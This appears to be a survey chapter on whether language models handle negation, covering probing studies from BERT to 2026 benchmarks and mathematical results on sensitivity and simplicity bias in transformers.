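DA, ESIM and SPINN all got between 1% and 2% of the misleading overlap pairs right, but for different reasons. DA cannot represent word order, so no amount of training data would have let it solve the subject-object swaps. ESIM can represent word order but did not use it. SPINN had the parse of each sentence and still failed. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether better data would fix a given model.

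The same difficulty arises with BERT, which might match each word of the hypothesis with its copy in the premise, or might roughly summarize what each sentence is about and compare the summaries. Either method would lead it to accept that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The actor paid the doctor". Only the first depends on attention between matching tokens, but both get the same score on HANS.

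Comparing models does not solve this problem when they differ in several ways at once. BERT differs from the bag of vectors and from ESIM in its attention, size and pretraining, and any of these could explain the differences in their scores. The experiments that change only the data avoid this difficulty, and they show that models with unchanged attention can gain or lose the overlap cue. They do not show whether a model without attention would have needed more examples to learn that cue, or would have learned a different one from the same examples.

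## Whether models take account of negation, from BERT to 2026

A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not" gives the word too much influence. Language models also make the opposite error, responding to a sentence as if "not" were absent. Pretrained models do this even before fine-tuning, so the skewed labels in NLI data cannot fully explain it.

### "Birds cannot fly"

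*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) adds negations to LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements used to test which facts a model learned in pretraining. It compares the words that five models predict for the blank with and without the negation. The correct completions of "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" should differ, so a model that predicts the same word for both has probably ignored the negation.

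The large version of BERT completed both sentences with "fly" and gave the word slightly more probability after "cannot". It also gave "Plato" as both what Platonism is named after and what it is not named after. Negation did sometimes change the answer. For example, BERT gave Toyota as the owner of Lexus and Ferrari as a company that does not own it.

The table gives the percentage of statements for which a model's first choice stayed the same after negation:

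| Source of the statements | BERT-large | Transformer-XL | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense facts | 31.3% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| Reading-comprehension questions | 41.9% | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Wikidata, many subjects to one object | 45.0% | 46.6% | 89.4% |
| Wikidata, many subjects to many objects | 54.2% | 44.2% | 80.5% |

Adding the negation changed BERT's top-ranked word in about half the cases or more, but the rest of its ranking changed little. On these four sets, the correlation between its rankings of possible words with and without the negation was between 0.85 and 0.89.

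ELMo, a recurrent network with no self-attention, repeated its answer more often than either transformer on all four sets. On a smaller set of one-to-one relations, Transformer-XL did so most often, at 88.7%. The three models differ in size and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture, but they show that a model can disregard "not" without self-attention.

BERT did even worse on statements about categories, such as "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". It always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in the affirmative versions, but never in the negative versions. Psychologists had found the same pattern in 1983 when they measured people's brain responses to these sentences, with "bird" the more expected word even after "is not a". People know what "not" means, so a quick expectation about the next word may be a poor measure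 of whether a reader has understood the sentence.

BERT did much better on sentences that people might actually say. For "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", "easy" is a true ending and "difficult" a false one. BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability in all eight natural negative sentences, but in none of eight less natural ones, on topics such as whether vitamins are good. The natural sentences probably resemble text in BERT's pretraining data, so it could have got them right without a general understanding of "not".

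Kassner and Schütze suspect that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in text, but one of their experiments suggests rarity is not the only reason. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", where x is one of 200 invented subjects. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones that it could have inferred from their counterparts in the corpus. After it was fine-tuned to classify sentences as true or false, it classified all unseen sentences correctly.

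Choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than choosing one of 20 adjectives, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But both cases used the same architecture, which could evidently learn what "not" does in this small world once the training objective required it.

### Tests that supply their own context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that the models in earlier tests failed to work out the context, which made them look worse at negation than they were. A sentence like "Birds cannot fly" is hard to judge without context, because it is false in a biology lesson but reasonable from someone looking at an ostrich.

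Their own test supplies the context in each item, such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to", followed by a blank. Any verb except "sail" would fit. In the positive version, Jessica tries to sail as often as possible, and repeating the verb is fine. The best model, RoBERTa-large after further training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8% of negated items and 52% of positive ones. When the second sentence was about a different person, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were not avoiding every verb that follows "doesn't".

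The result also depended on the verb in the item. After the same further training, BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in almost 40% of cases when that verb was its first guess for the person's hobby, but in around 2% when the verb was its 50th guess or lower.

Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that nearly all the models they tested are sensitive to negation. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found this conclusion too generous. The positive and negative items differ in more than the negation, and adding even one small word can change the results greatly. BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in 3.3% of negated items with a plain second sentence and in 73.6% when that sentence contained "really". The scoring also gives a model credit for avoiding a verb that it would not have repeated in the positive version either.

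Kletz and colleagues therefore used pairs that differ only in the negation, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to", again followed by a blank. For each model, they kept only the verbs that it repeated in this positive version, so repetition starts at 100%. They then measured how many points it fell after each of four changes:

| Change | Should repetition fall? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
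|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like" in the first sentence | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 82.8 |
| "isn't happy" in the second sentence | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 |
| Both negations | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 43.5 |
| "very happy" in the second sentence | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 26.0 |

BERT-base reacted more to "very" than to "not". BERT-large's fall of 44.7 points for "isn't happy" is weak evidence that it takes account of negation, because "very" caused a fall of 42.9. Only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, though its result is less clear than Kletz and colleagues suggest. Its score fell by 43.5 points for a double negation, which is a large fall given that the double negation makes repetition natural again. It also still ranked the excluded verb first in 17% of cases with "doesn't like" and 35% with "isn't happy".

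RoBERTa-large connected the negation with the right person. "Doesn't like" lowered repetition by 64 points when both sentences used the same name, but by only 2 to 11 points when the second sentence named someone else.

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same kind of self-attention, so the gap between them most likely comes from pretraining. They also split words into tokens differently, which affected the choice of verbs. Their shared kind of attention allowed RoBERTa-large's better result but did not guarantee a good one for BERT-large.

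### A label cue and an operator

Fine-tuned models can rely too much on "not" in one task while pretrained models ignore it in another, because the two tasks need different information. A model can use "not" as a cue for a label just by detecting the word. To interpret it as negation, the model has to find the words it applies to, work out what reversing their meaning implies, and change its answer accordingly.

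The two uses also differ in how much they help during training. The cue helps predict labels in NLI data, but the operator often helps very little in predicting the next word during pretraining. Few words fit after "A robin is a", but so many fit after "A robin is not a" that ruling out "bird" barely narrows the choice.

One would expect a model fine-tuned on NLI data to overreact to "not" in any hypothesis. Sullivan (2024), in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, found a case where this does not happen. He took six NLI models from three transformer families (RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa) and put "it is not true that" in front of each hypothesis, up to several times over. One prefix turns entailment into contradiction and contradiction into entailment, and leaves neutral pairs neutral. Two prefixes cancel out. The three labels were equally common, so each possible rule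 predicts a different pattern of scores for a model that otherwise makes no mistakes:

| Rule | Odd number of prefixes | Even number of prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prefixes | 33% | 100% |
| Answer "contradiction" if "not" occurs | 33% | 33% |
| Apply the negations | 100% | 100% |
| Average of Sullivan's six models | 32–36% | 72–86% |

The models came closest to ignoring the prefixes, treating "not" neither as an operator nor as a sign of contradiction. NLI models apparently learn a narrower cue than "any negation word", perhaps because crowd workers rarely began a hypothesis with these prefixes. Sullivan thinks the models learned during fine-tuning to treat the prefix as a distraction. But his experiments begin with models that were already fine-tuned, so the behavior could also come from pretraining.

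He then trained the models further on examples with the prefix. After training on single prefixes, they scored 86% on three prefixes and 39% on two. They had learned to swap the labels whenever the phrase appeared, no matter how many times, so this rule also depends only on whether a cue is present. After training on one to five prefixes, all three RoBERTa models scored above 90% on both six and seven prefixes, but the BART and DeBERTa models scored 30% to 34% on six.

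The RoBERTa models' success only partly carried over to "it is false that", which means the same thing. One model failed when the phrase was repeated more than twice, and the accuracy of the other two fell sharply at five repetitions. Before the extra training, all three models represented "false" and "not true" almost identically, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Afterwards, the similarity was between 0.27 and 0.71.

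Part of the difficulty is unrelated to negation, because the models also had to tell odd numbers of prefixes from even ones. Sullivan proves that, for inputs up to any fixed length, some transformer encoder can handle every combination of such prefixes correctly. He therefore suggests that the data or the training procedure is at fault rather than the architecture. The theorem supports only part of that suggestion. It shows that the architecture can represent the right rule if the text is first recoded suitably, but it does not show whether training would find that rule. Attention could still make the rule hard to find.

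### Generative models up to 2023

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested GPT-style models on negation tasks. In one task, a model completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of". Its error score was the share of its top guesses, weighted by probability, that appeared on a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller". Error rose with size among the open models but stayed below 0.15, and the larger GPT-3, with 175 billion learned weights, scored 0.172.

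This result is a well-known example of inverse scaling, where performance falls as models grow. But a small model that has learned little about ibuprofen will rarely give one of the listed wrong answers, so it scores well even if its answers make no sense. Larger models may therefore score worse because they recall facts better, not because they are less sensitive to "not". Truong and colleagues also link the trend to memorisation and acknowledge that the score is imperfect.

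The NLI results do not have this problem. On SNLI pairs with an added "not", where guessing gives 33%, GPT-3 scored 26.7%. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 64.0%, and 67.3% when the prompt included a note that the question required reasoning about negation. FLAN-T5, another instruction-trained model, beat GPT-3 on most of the NLI sets despite being about a sixteenth of the size. Here, the kind of training mattered far more than scale. OpenAI had not disclosed InstructGPT's training data, which may have included similar questions.

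InstructGPT still failed on one kind of inference. If a man does not own a dog, he may still own some other mammal. On pairs like this, InstructGPT scored 47.0%, slightly worse than guessing, and the hint about negation lowered its score to 40.0%. Truong and colleagues think the model had learned the rule for positive sentences, where owning a dog does entail owning a mammal, and applied it even when the sentence contained "not". They cautioned that their main findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well on some of the hardest examples in a small trial.

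At that time, asking models to reason step by step did not reliably correct their errors with negation. *ScoNe* (2023) tested InstructGPT on NLI pairs in which none, one or both of two negations affect the label, and most prompts failed, including those that asked for intermediate steps. RoBERTa and DeBERTa solved these pairs after fine-tuning on many examples. InstructGPT succeeded when a short story required the same reasoning, so it could evidently reason about negation, but not in the NLI format, which was too unlike the text it had learned from.

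*This is not a Dataset* (2023) introduced a benchmark of roughly 400,000 sentences, on which the largest open models of the time judged affirmative sentences well but negative ones badly. Fine-tuning on negative sentences helped, but the improvement did not generalise well.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Much of newer models' apparent trouble with negation may be a preference for one answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They computed each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and where "no" is correct, and kept the lower figure. A model that always answers "no" would score 50% on a balanced test but 0% on this measure. As of July 2026, only nine of the 29 models beat chance.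 Most models, including some reasoning models, favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the question's logic, even when the question contained no negation. The models tested were mainly ones with downloadable weights, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

The same preference makes the most alarming figures on negation harder to interpret. *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, an audit from January 2026, measured how often models endorse an action in an ethical dilemma under different wordings. Open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the statement was that someone should do it. When the statement was negated, as in "They should NOT rob the store", they disagreed with it 80% of the time, which counts as endorsing the action. With a more complex negated wording, endorsement rose to 97%. Hasan and colleagues cite similar figures from an audit by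 Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* interprets its results as the models' failure to suppress "rob the store" after "NOT". If every answer was either "agree" or "disagree", the models disagreed with the positive statement 71% of the time and with the negative one 80%. Ignoring "NOT" would make the two rates equal, but so would disagreeing with everything.

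*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tries to separate such causes. It corrects for a model's tendency to answer one way, then distinguishes models that change their answers too little under negation from those that change them too much. Only the models that change their answers too little are insensitive to negation in the sense of the BERT experiments.

The form of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that begin "Is it incorrect that" with questions that begin "Is it not correct that", which have the same literal meaning, and found that accuracy differed by up to 64 points. This may be because the model has to combine two words to interpret "not correct", while "incorrect" is a single word. But as Hasan and colleagues recognise, "Is it not correct that" also sounds like an invitation to say yes. A model that interprets the question this way is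 following ordinary English usage, but the benchmark counts its answer as wrong.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026) finds a comparable effect in instructions. Patterns of compliance differed between direct negation, more complex negation, and wordings based on avoiding or excluding something, even though the requirement and the automatic check stayed the same.

Some apparent errors could come from a disagreement about what "not" means. A passenger who finds no 9 o'clock train on a timetable will conclude that there isn't one, but in classical logic that doesn't follow. Many logic programs do reason this way, using default negation, in which "not p" holds if p cannot be proved. *Not What You Meant* (September 2026) introduces a generator of test problems that specify such a reading, with answers certified by a solver, so that a model's errors cannot be due merely to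 ambiguity about which convention applies.

### Missed or outweighed

The simplest sign that a model is insensitive to negation is that its answer stays the same when the prompt is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that this is still common in recent models. The model may never have connected "not" with the words it applies to, or it may have done so and still assigned the original answer a higher probability than any other. For example, if "fly" starts with a score of 5 and its nearest rival with 2, a negation that lowers "fly" to 3 still leaves it as the answer.

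Some of the older results fit the second possibility. Kassner and Schütze noticed that probabilities were generally somewhat lower in the negated sentences, except for "fly". In Gubelmann and Handschuh's test, BERT-large almost always avoided excluded verbs that were unlikely to begin with, but often repeated ones it already favoured. A modest effect of negation competing with a strong association would produce this pattern. However, the results for unlikely verbs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model might have avoided many of those verbs anyway.

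The vectors inside the models give more direct evidence. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained a small classifier to tell whether a sentence contains "not", using only the vector of one other word in the sentence. With vectors from BERT-base, the classifier was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention had therefore carried some information about "not" to the vectors of other words, even though BERT-base hardly reacted to negation in the fill-in-the-blank test.

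Information about "not" was slightly stronger in words within the negation scope than in words equally far from "not" but outside it. This need not mean that BERT represents scope, because information about other words was also stronger within a single clause. A classifier's ability to detect the information also does not prove that BERT uses it to fill a blank. To test this, researchers have to change what a model's attention heads pass on about "not" and see whether its answer changes.

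## What mathematics says attention finds easy and hard

A rule that only detects "not" and a rule that applies it can both fit the same training data. Which one a transformer learns depends partly on how easily training can reach each. Researchers have studied this with strings of bits instead of sentences, because they can calculate exactly how complex a rule on bits is.

### Average sensitivity

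A Boolean function takes a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. In a simple model of text, a bit could record whether the word "not" is present or whether an adjective is positive. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ inputs:

$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

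Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

A rule that outputs "negative" whenever "not" is present depends on one bit. For every input, that bit is the only one that changes the output when flipped, so the rule's average sensitivity is 1.

Now suppose a review contains three adjectives, each positive or negative, and the rule outputs the majority sentiment. In two of the eight possible inputs, all three adjectives agree, and no single change affects the output. In the other six, two adjectives agree and the third differs, and changing either of the two that agree changes the output. The average number of single changes that alter the output is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2) / 8, or 1.5.

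Applying a negation is more sensitive than either. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Swapping the adjective or adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment, so the average sensitivity is 2. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Parity extends it to any number of bits by checking whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so flipping any single bit always changes the result.

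| Rule | Bits it uses | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Single cue | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three words | 3 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive-or of polarity and negation | 2 | 2 |
| Parity over *n* words | *n* | *n* |

The majority rule uses more words than the exclusive-or but is less sensitive, because its words are partly redundant. Among the language tests, Sullivan's stack of "it is not true that" prefixes is closest to parity, since the answer depends on whether the number of prefixes is odd or even.

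Average sensitivity counts only single changes to the input, but turning "The doctor paid the actor" into "The actor paid the doctor" changes two words at once. It is therefore more useful for studying cue words and negation than for studying the overlap cue. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has other drawbacks and proposes replacing it with a measure based on random noise in the input.

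### Why one word has little effect in a long text

If an attention head gives all *n* tokens in a text the same weight, each weight is 1/*n*, so changing one token's value from 0 to 1 raises the average by 1/*n*. That is 0.05 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.0005 in a text of 2,000.

A head can give "not" a higher score than the other words, but the same lead produces a smaller attention weight as the text grows. The score of 5 gave "not" a weight of 0.89 among 20 tokens, but it gives only 0.43 among 200 and 0.07 among 2,000. To keep the weight at 0.89 among 2,000 tokens, the score would have to rise to about 9.7.

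Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one token changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the input length. The parity of a bit string changes whenever one bit flips, so such a model cannot compute parity with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long inputs.

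But the bound also predicts trouble with rules that transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give the example of a function that outputs the first bit of its input, and mention two ways around the bound. The attention scores can grow with the logarithm of the text's length, as in the example above, or the model can use layer normalisation, as nearly all transformers do. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides the result by the spread of the entries, so if the spread is only 0.001, a difference of 0.001 becomes a difference of 1.

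In 2022, Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation to hand-build a transformer that computes parity, but they could not train a transformer to learn the same solution. Dilution therefore does not fully explain why parity is hard, because part of the difficulty is finding suitable weights through training.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin proved a theorem about this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. It concerns the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every setting of a model's weights and which training moves down. A minimum in this landscape is sharp if tiny changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they barely raise it.

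To measure sharpness, Hahn and Rofin add a random change of size $\rho$ to the weights and compute the average squared change in the model's output, $L_{\rho,n}$, over all inputs of length *n*. For a transformer $T$ that outputs 1 or −1, they prove that, on very long inputs and for very small changes to the weights,

$$L_{\rho,n}(T)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{s_n(T)}{n}-\delta$$

where $s_n(T)$ is the average sensitivity on inputs of length *n*. The term $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the model's vectors get longer. The theorem requires vectors more than 12 times as long as the number of layers, which typical models easily satisfy. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA, for example, has vectors of length 4,096 and 32 layers.

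For parity, $s_n/n$ is 1, so the mean squared change in the output is about 1 however small the change to the weights, provided the inputs are long enough. The change would be just as large if the altered model output 0, halfway between the two answers, on every input.

The proof has two main steps. First, if the weights stay within fixed bounds, computing a highly sensitive function requires layer normalisation to amplify more strongly as inputs get longer, which is possible only when some vectors have a spread close to zero. Second, a small random change to the weights almost always increases that spread. This sharply reduces the amplification and removes most of the sensitivity, so the altered model can no longer compute anything like the original function.

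Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with input length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also trained transformers on a sample of the inputs to random 10-bit functions. The models learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, and smaller samples lowered sensitivity further. The training examples did not determine the outputs for the remaining inputs, so this is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

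Intermediate steps remove the problem, because a model that writes down the running parity after each bit only has to combine the previous result with the next bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays low however long the input is. Sharpness also remained low in this setup, even at lengths of around 300. This could help explain why writing out steps helps on long problems, but a sentence with one or two negations already has low sensitivity.

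Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem covers only very long inputs, functions with a single output, and encoders like BERT, which have no causal mask. They also note that it describes the loss landscape but does not prove which minimum training will reach. A more important limit for shortcuts is that the theorem gives no reason why a single cue and a single negation should differ in difficulty for a transformer, because $s_n/n$ is 1/*n* for the cue and 2/*n* for the negation, and both go to zero.

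Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use a different criterion. They count the inputs at which a function has zero sensitivity, meaning that no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that a function with very few such inputs occupies a negligible part of the space of possible weights once inputs are long enough, so random initialisation will almost surely miss it. The result applies to parity, but also to the exclusive-or of two fixed bits and to the function that outputs the first bit, which has an average sensitivity of just 1.

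This result seems to make even a single cue unlearnable, but "long enough" is doing much of the work. The number of zero-sensitivity inputs that Kövér and colleagues require is

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

for inputs of length $N$, vectors of length $D$ and $L$ layers. With vectors of length 512 and six layers, the exponent is about 37.6. Until $N$ reaches roughly 310, the required number is larger than the number of bit strings that exist, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs. Nor is "not" tied to one position in real text. If a rule looks for the word in any of ten positions, 1,013 of the 1,024 possible inputs have zero sensitivity: with two or more occurrences no single change matters. The cue in its natural form is safely on the learnable side, and so is a rule that combines the presence of "not" with the presence of "bad".

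### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

Many neural networks prefer simple functions, so these results are relevant to attention only if transformers prefer them more strongly than other networks do. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

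When their weights were drawn at random from a wide range, untrained transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. Untrained LSTMs had clearly higher sensitivity, though still below *n*/2, the average for a random Boolean function of *n* bits. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was much smaller, but transformers were still lower. In another test, about one in 30,000 random LSTMs computed the parity of five bits, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

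In the wide-range case, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the random transformers' attention weights looked like hard attention, in which each token draws on very few others. Dilution therefore probably doesn't explain the low sensitivity in this case. A function that depends on only a few tokens also has low sensitivity, so attention can lead to low sensitivity whether it spreads its weight widely or concentrates it.

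Next, both kinds of model were trained to fit 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both reached zero training error, but the transformers' functions were much less sensitive. Since the labels were random, there was no correct rule to find, so the difference came from the models.

They then used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the bits. In one task the label was the parity of 4 out of 40 bits, and the models had to use 30,000 examples to work out which 4. A mixed task used 15,000 strings of 30 bits. The label was the parity of all the bits if the first bit was 1, and the parity of four of them if it was 0.

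| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit it | Learned it |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | Learned it | About 50% on new examples |
| Mixed task, strings labelled by all bits | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Mixed task, strings labelled by 4 bits | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Transformers also classified new examples of the 4-bit task perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were flipped. Their accuracy on the training set levelled off at the share of correct labels, so at that stage they had not memorised the errors. LSTMs fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and did no better than chance on new examples.

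The mixed task gives the clearest evidence of a difference between architectures, because both models were trained on the same strings and labels but learned opposite halves of the task. What counts as simple depends partly on the architecture. An LSTM reads one bit at a time and can compute full parity by storing a single bit. For sparse parity, it must also identify which positions matter, while a transformer can attend directly to them.

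Transformers overfitted when given 1,000 examples of the 4-bit task, and they did not generalise well with 5 relevant bits out of 100. When Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols between the bits to vary the length, the two architectures performed about equally. This version is more like text because the relevant bits no longer have fixed positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues also caution that a bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers do well on sparse functions, since the bias and the success could have separate causes.

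### From bit strings to sentences

A single negation is a sparse function because it depends on only two things, the word "not" and whatever it reverses. Its sensitivity stays at 2 no matter how long the text is. If anything, these results suggest that transformers should be good at picking out the two relevant words from many others, and none of them implies that a transformer can't learn a single negation at ordinary lengths.

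These results suggest that a model will tend to learn the simpler of two rules when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose that in some NLI training set no premise contains a negation, and each hypothesis repeats its premise with or without "not". The correct rule answers "contradiction" if exactly one of the two sentences is negated, and it has a sensitivity of 2. The single-word rule answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", and it has a sensitivity of 1. Both rules get every training example right, so a learner that prefers low sensitivity would pick the single-word rule.

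This step from bit strings to language is an inference. The experiments compared rules whose numbers of inputs were much further apart than 1 and 2, such as the parity of 4 bits and of 30. They also gave the models uniformly random bits, while the words in a sentence depend heavily on each other. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the general idea in text. It reports that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among few tokens before interactions among many.

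Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured sensitivity in 15 real language tasks. They used block sensitivity, roughly the number of separate parts of a text that could each be rewritten on its own to change the label. The measure weights each part by how much the label varies across its likely rewrites. They did not flip one word at a time because this often produces nonsense and because a phrase may repeat the same information several times. The language model XLNet proposed likely rewrites, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa usually supplied the new labels.

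The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a block sensitivity of 0.93. Replacing one adjective rarely makes the review negative, because the others are still positive. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, and the models produced three separate edits that made it negative. One changed it to "Not a funny story, just bad behavior."

Sentiment tasks had low values, mostly below 3. The highest averages came from three tasks that require reasoning, including RTE, a small NLI dataset. In one RTE example, the premise says that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the hypothesis is that he worked there. Based on the models' output, changing any one of five separate parts, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis, could change the answer. People also found more ways to change the label in RTE than in film reviews, so RoBERTa's errors alone do not explain the difference.

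If sensitivity makes language tasks hard, models should do worse on tasks with more of it. Hahn and colleagues compared each model's improvement over always giving the most common label:

| Model | Correlation between block sensitivity and improvement |
|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | −0.71 |
| BiLSTM without a pretrained language model | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 |

The prediction held for the two simple models but not for RoBERTa, the pretrained transformer. On film reviews, RoBERTa still made more errors on sensitive inputs, but it did better on them than the simple models did. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining builds representations from which a low-sensitivity rule can compute the answer. For example, if a word's vector already combined "not" with "bad", a classifier would need only that vector.

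These measurements weaken the case for attention as a cause of shortcuts in fine-tuned models. High sensitivity held back the two models without self-attention but not the pretrained transformer. Hahn and colleagues did not test a transformer without pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. Bhattamishra and colleagues did train transformers from scratch on two sets of film reviews, and they did not find that transformers ended up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs. Vasudeva and colleagues, by contrast, report in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025) that transformers had lower sensitivity than LSTMs on language tasks. The difference between the architectures is therefore less consistent for text than for bit strings.

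### Noise, robustness and a simplicity trap

A preference for insensitive rules can make a model more robust to noise in its input. If each bit of an input flips with probability *p*, the chance that the output changes is at most *p* times the function's average sensitivity. With a 2% chance per bit, the limit is 2% for a single cue, 4% for a negation and 40% for parity over 20 bits. Vasudeva and colleagues also studied this connection outside the Boolean setting. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that they found lower sensitivity went with better robustness and flatter minima. But insensitivity is a drawback for negation, because a model that ignores "not" is unaffected when someone omits the word by mistake but also misreads sentences that contain it.

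Even if a trained model tolerates errors in its input, it might not have been able to learn from data containing such errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trapped by Simplicity* by flipping some of the input bits in the training data while keeping the labels of the original strings, then testing the models on clean strings.

Transformers did much better than LSTMs at first. On three tasks where the label was the majority of three or five relevant bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 out of 20 bits from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did.

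But odd-numbered majorities and parities are unusual in that the true function is also the best predictor from noisy bits. Noise blurs fine distinctions, so the best predictor is usually simpler than the true function. At a flip rate of 20%, a random function on *n* bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.5*n*, while the best predictor from its noisy inputs has about 0.34*n*. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few bits. The models typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed on clean data, because they had learned the simpler function.

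The training objective alone could explain this failure, since the simpler function fits the noisy data better. To isolate the models' own bias, Peters and colleagues chose a target function that fits the noisy data about as well as its simpler alternative. The target outputs 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. With 20% noise, the best predictor outputs 1 if two, three or four of the noisy bits are 1.

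| | True function | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 when this many bits are 1 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Expected accuracy on noisy inputs | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 100% | 89% |

Transformers moved towards the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but because they memorised the noisy training data.

Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity. (The paper's abstract describes it as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula in the text subtracts sensitivity from the loss, which rewards high sensitivity.) When the data barely favoured either rule, a small penalty was enough for transformers to learn the true function, though only a narrow range of strengths worked. The penalty did not help on a task where the simpler rule fitted the noisy data much better. Still,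 the experiment shows that the architecture could represent the true function and that training could reach it.

Whether negation leads to this trap depends on how balanced the data are. The exclusive-or of two bits is a parity, so if both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, random flips never make a simpler rule the better guess. Real text is less balanced. Suppose 5% of premises contain a negation and a model misreads whether a premise is negated 10% of the time. When a premise looks negated, it really is negated only about a third of the time (0.045 out of 0.14). The model then makes the fewest errors by ignoring negation in the premise and going by "not" in the hypothesis, which is the single-word rule. Any model that minimises its errors would tend to learn this rule, with or without attention. A transformer's bias towards low sensitivity would strengthen that tendency.

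### How the causal mask favours some positions

The results on sensitivity treat all positions alike, but the causal mask in GPT-style models gives some tokens more influence than others even before training.

Take three tokens and let each one attend equally to itself and everything before it. The first token draws only on itself, the second gives weights of 1/2 to the first two, and the third gives 1/3 to all three. In a second layer with the same weights, the third token again takes a third from each position. But the vectors at those positions are now mixtures. The first is still pure, the second is half made up of the first, and the third contains a third of each. The last position therefore draws on the original tokens in these shares:

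$$\tfrac13(1,0,0)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)\approx(0.61,\ 0.28,\ 0.11)$$

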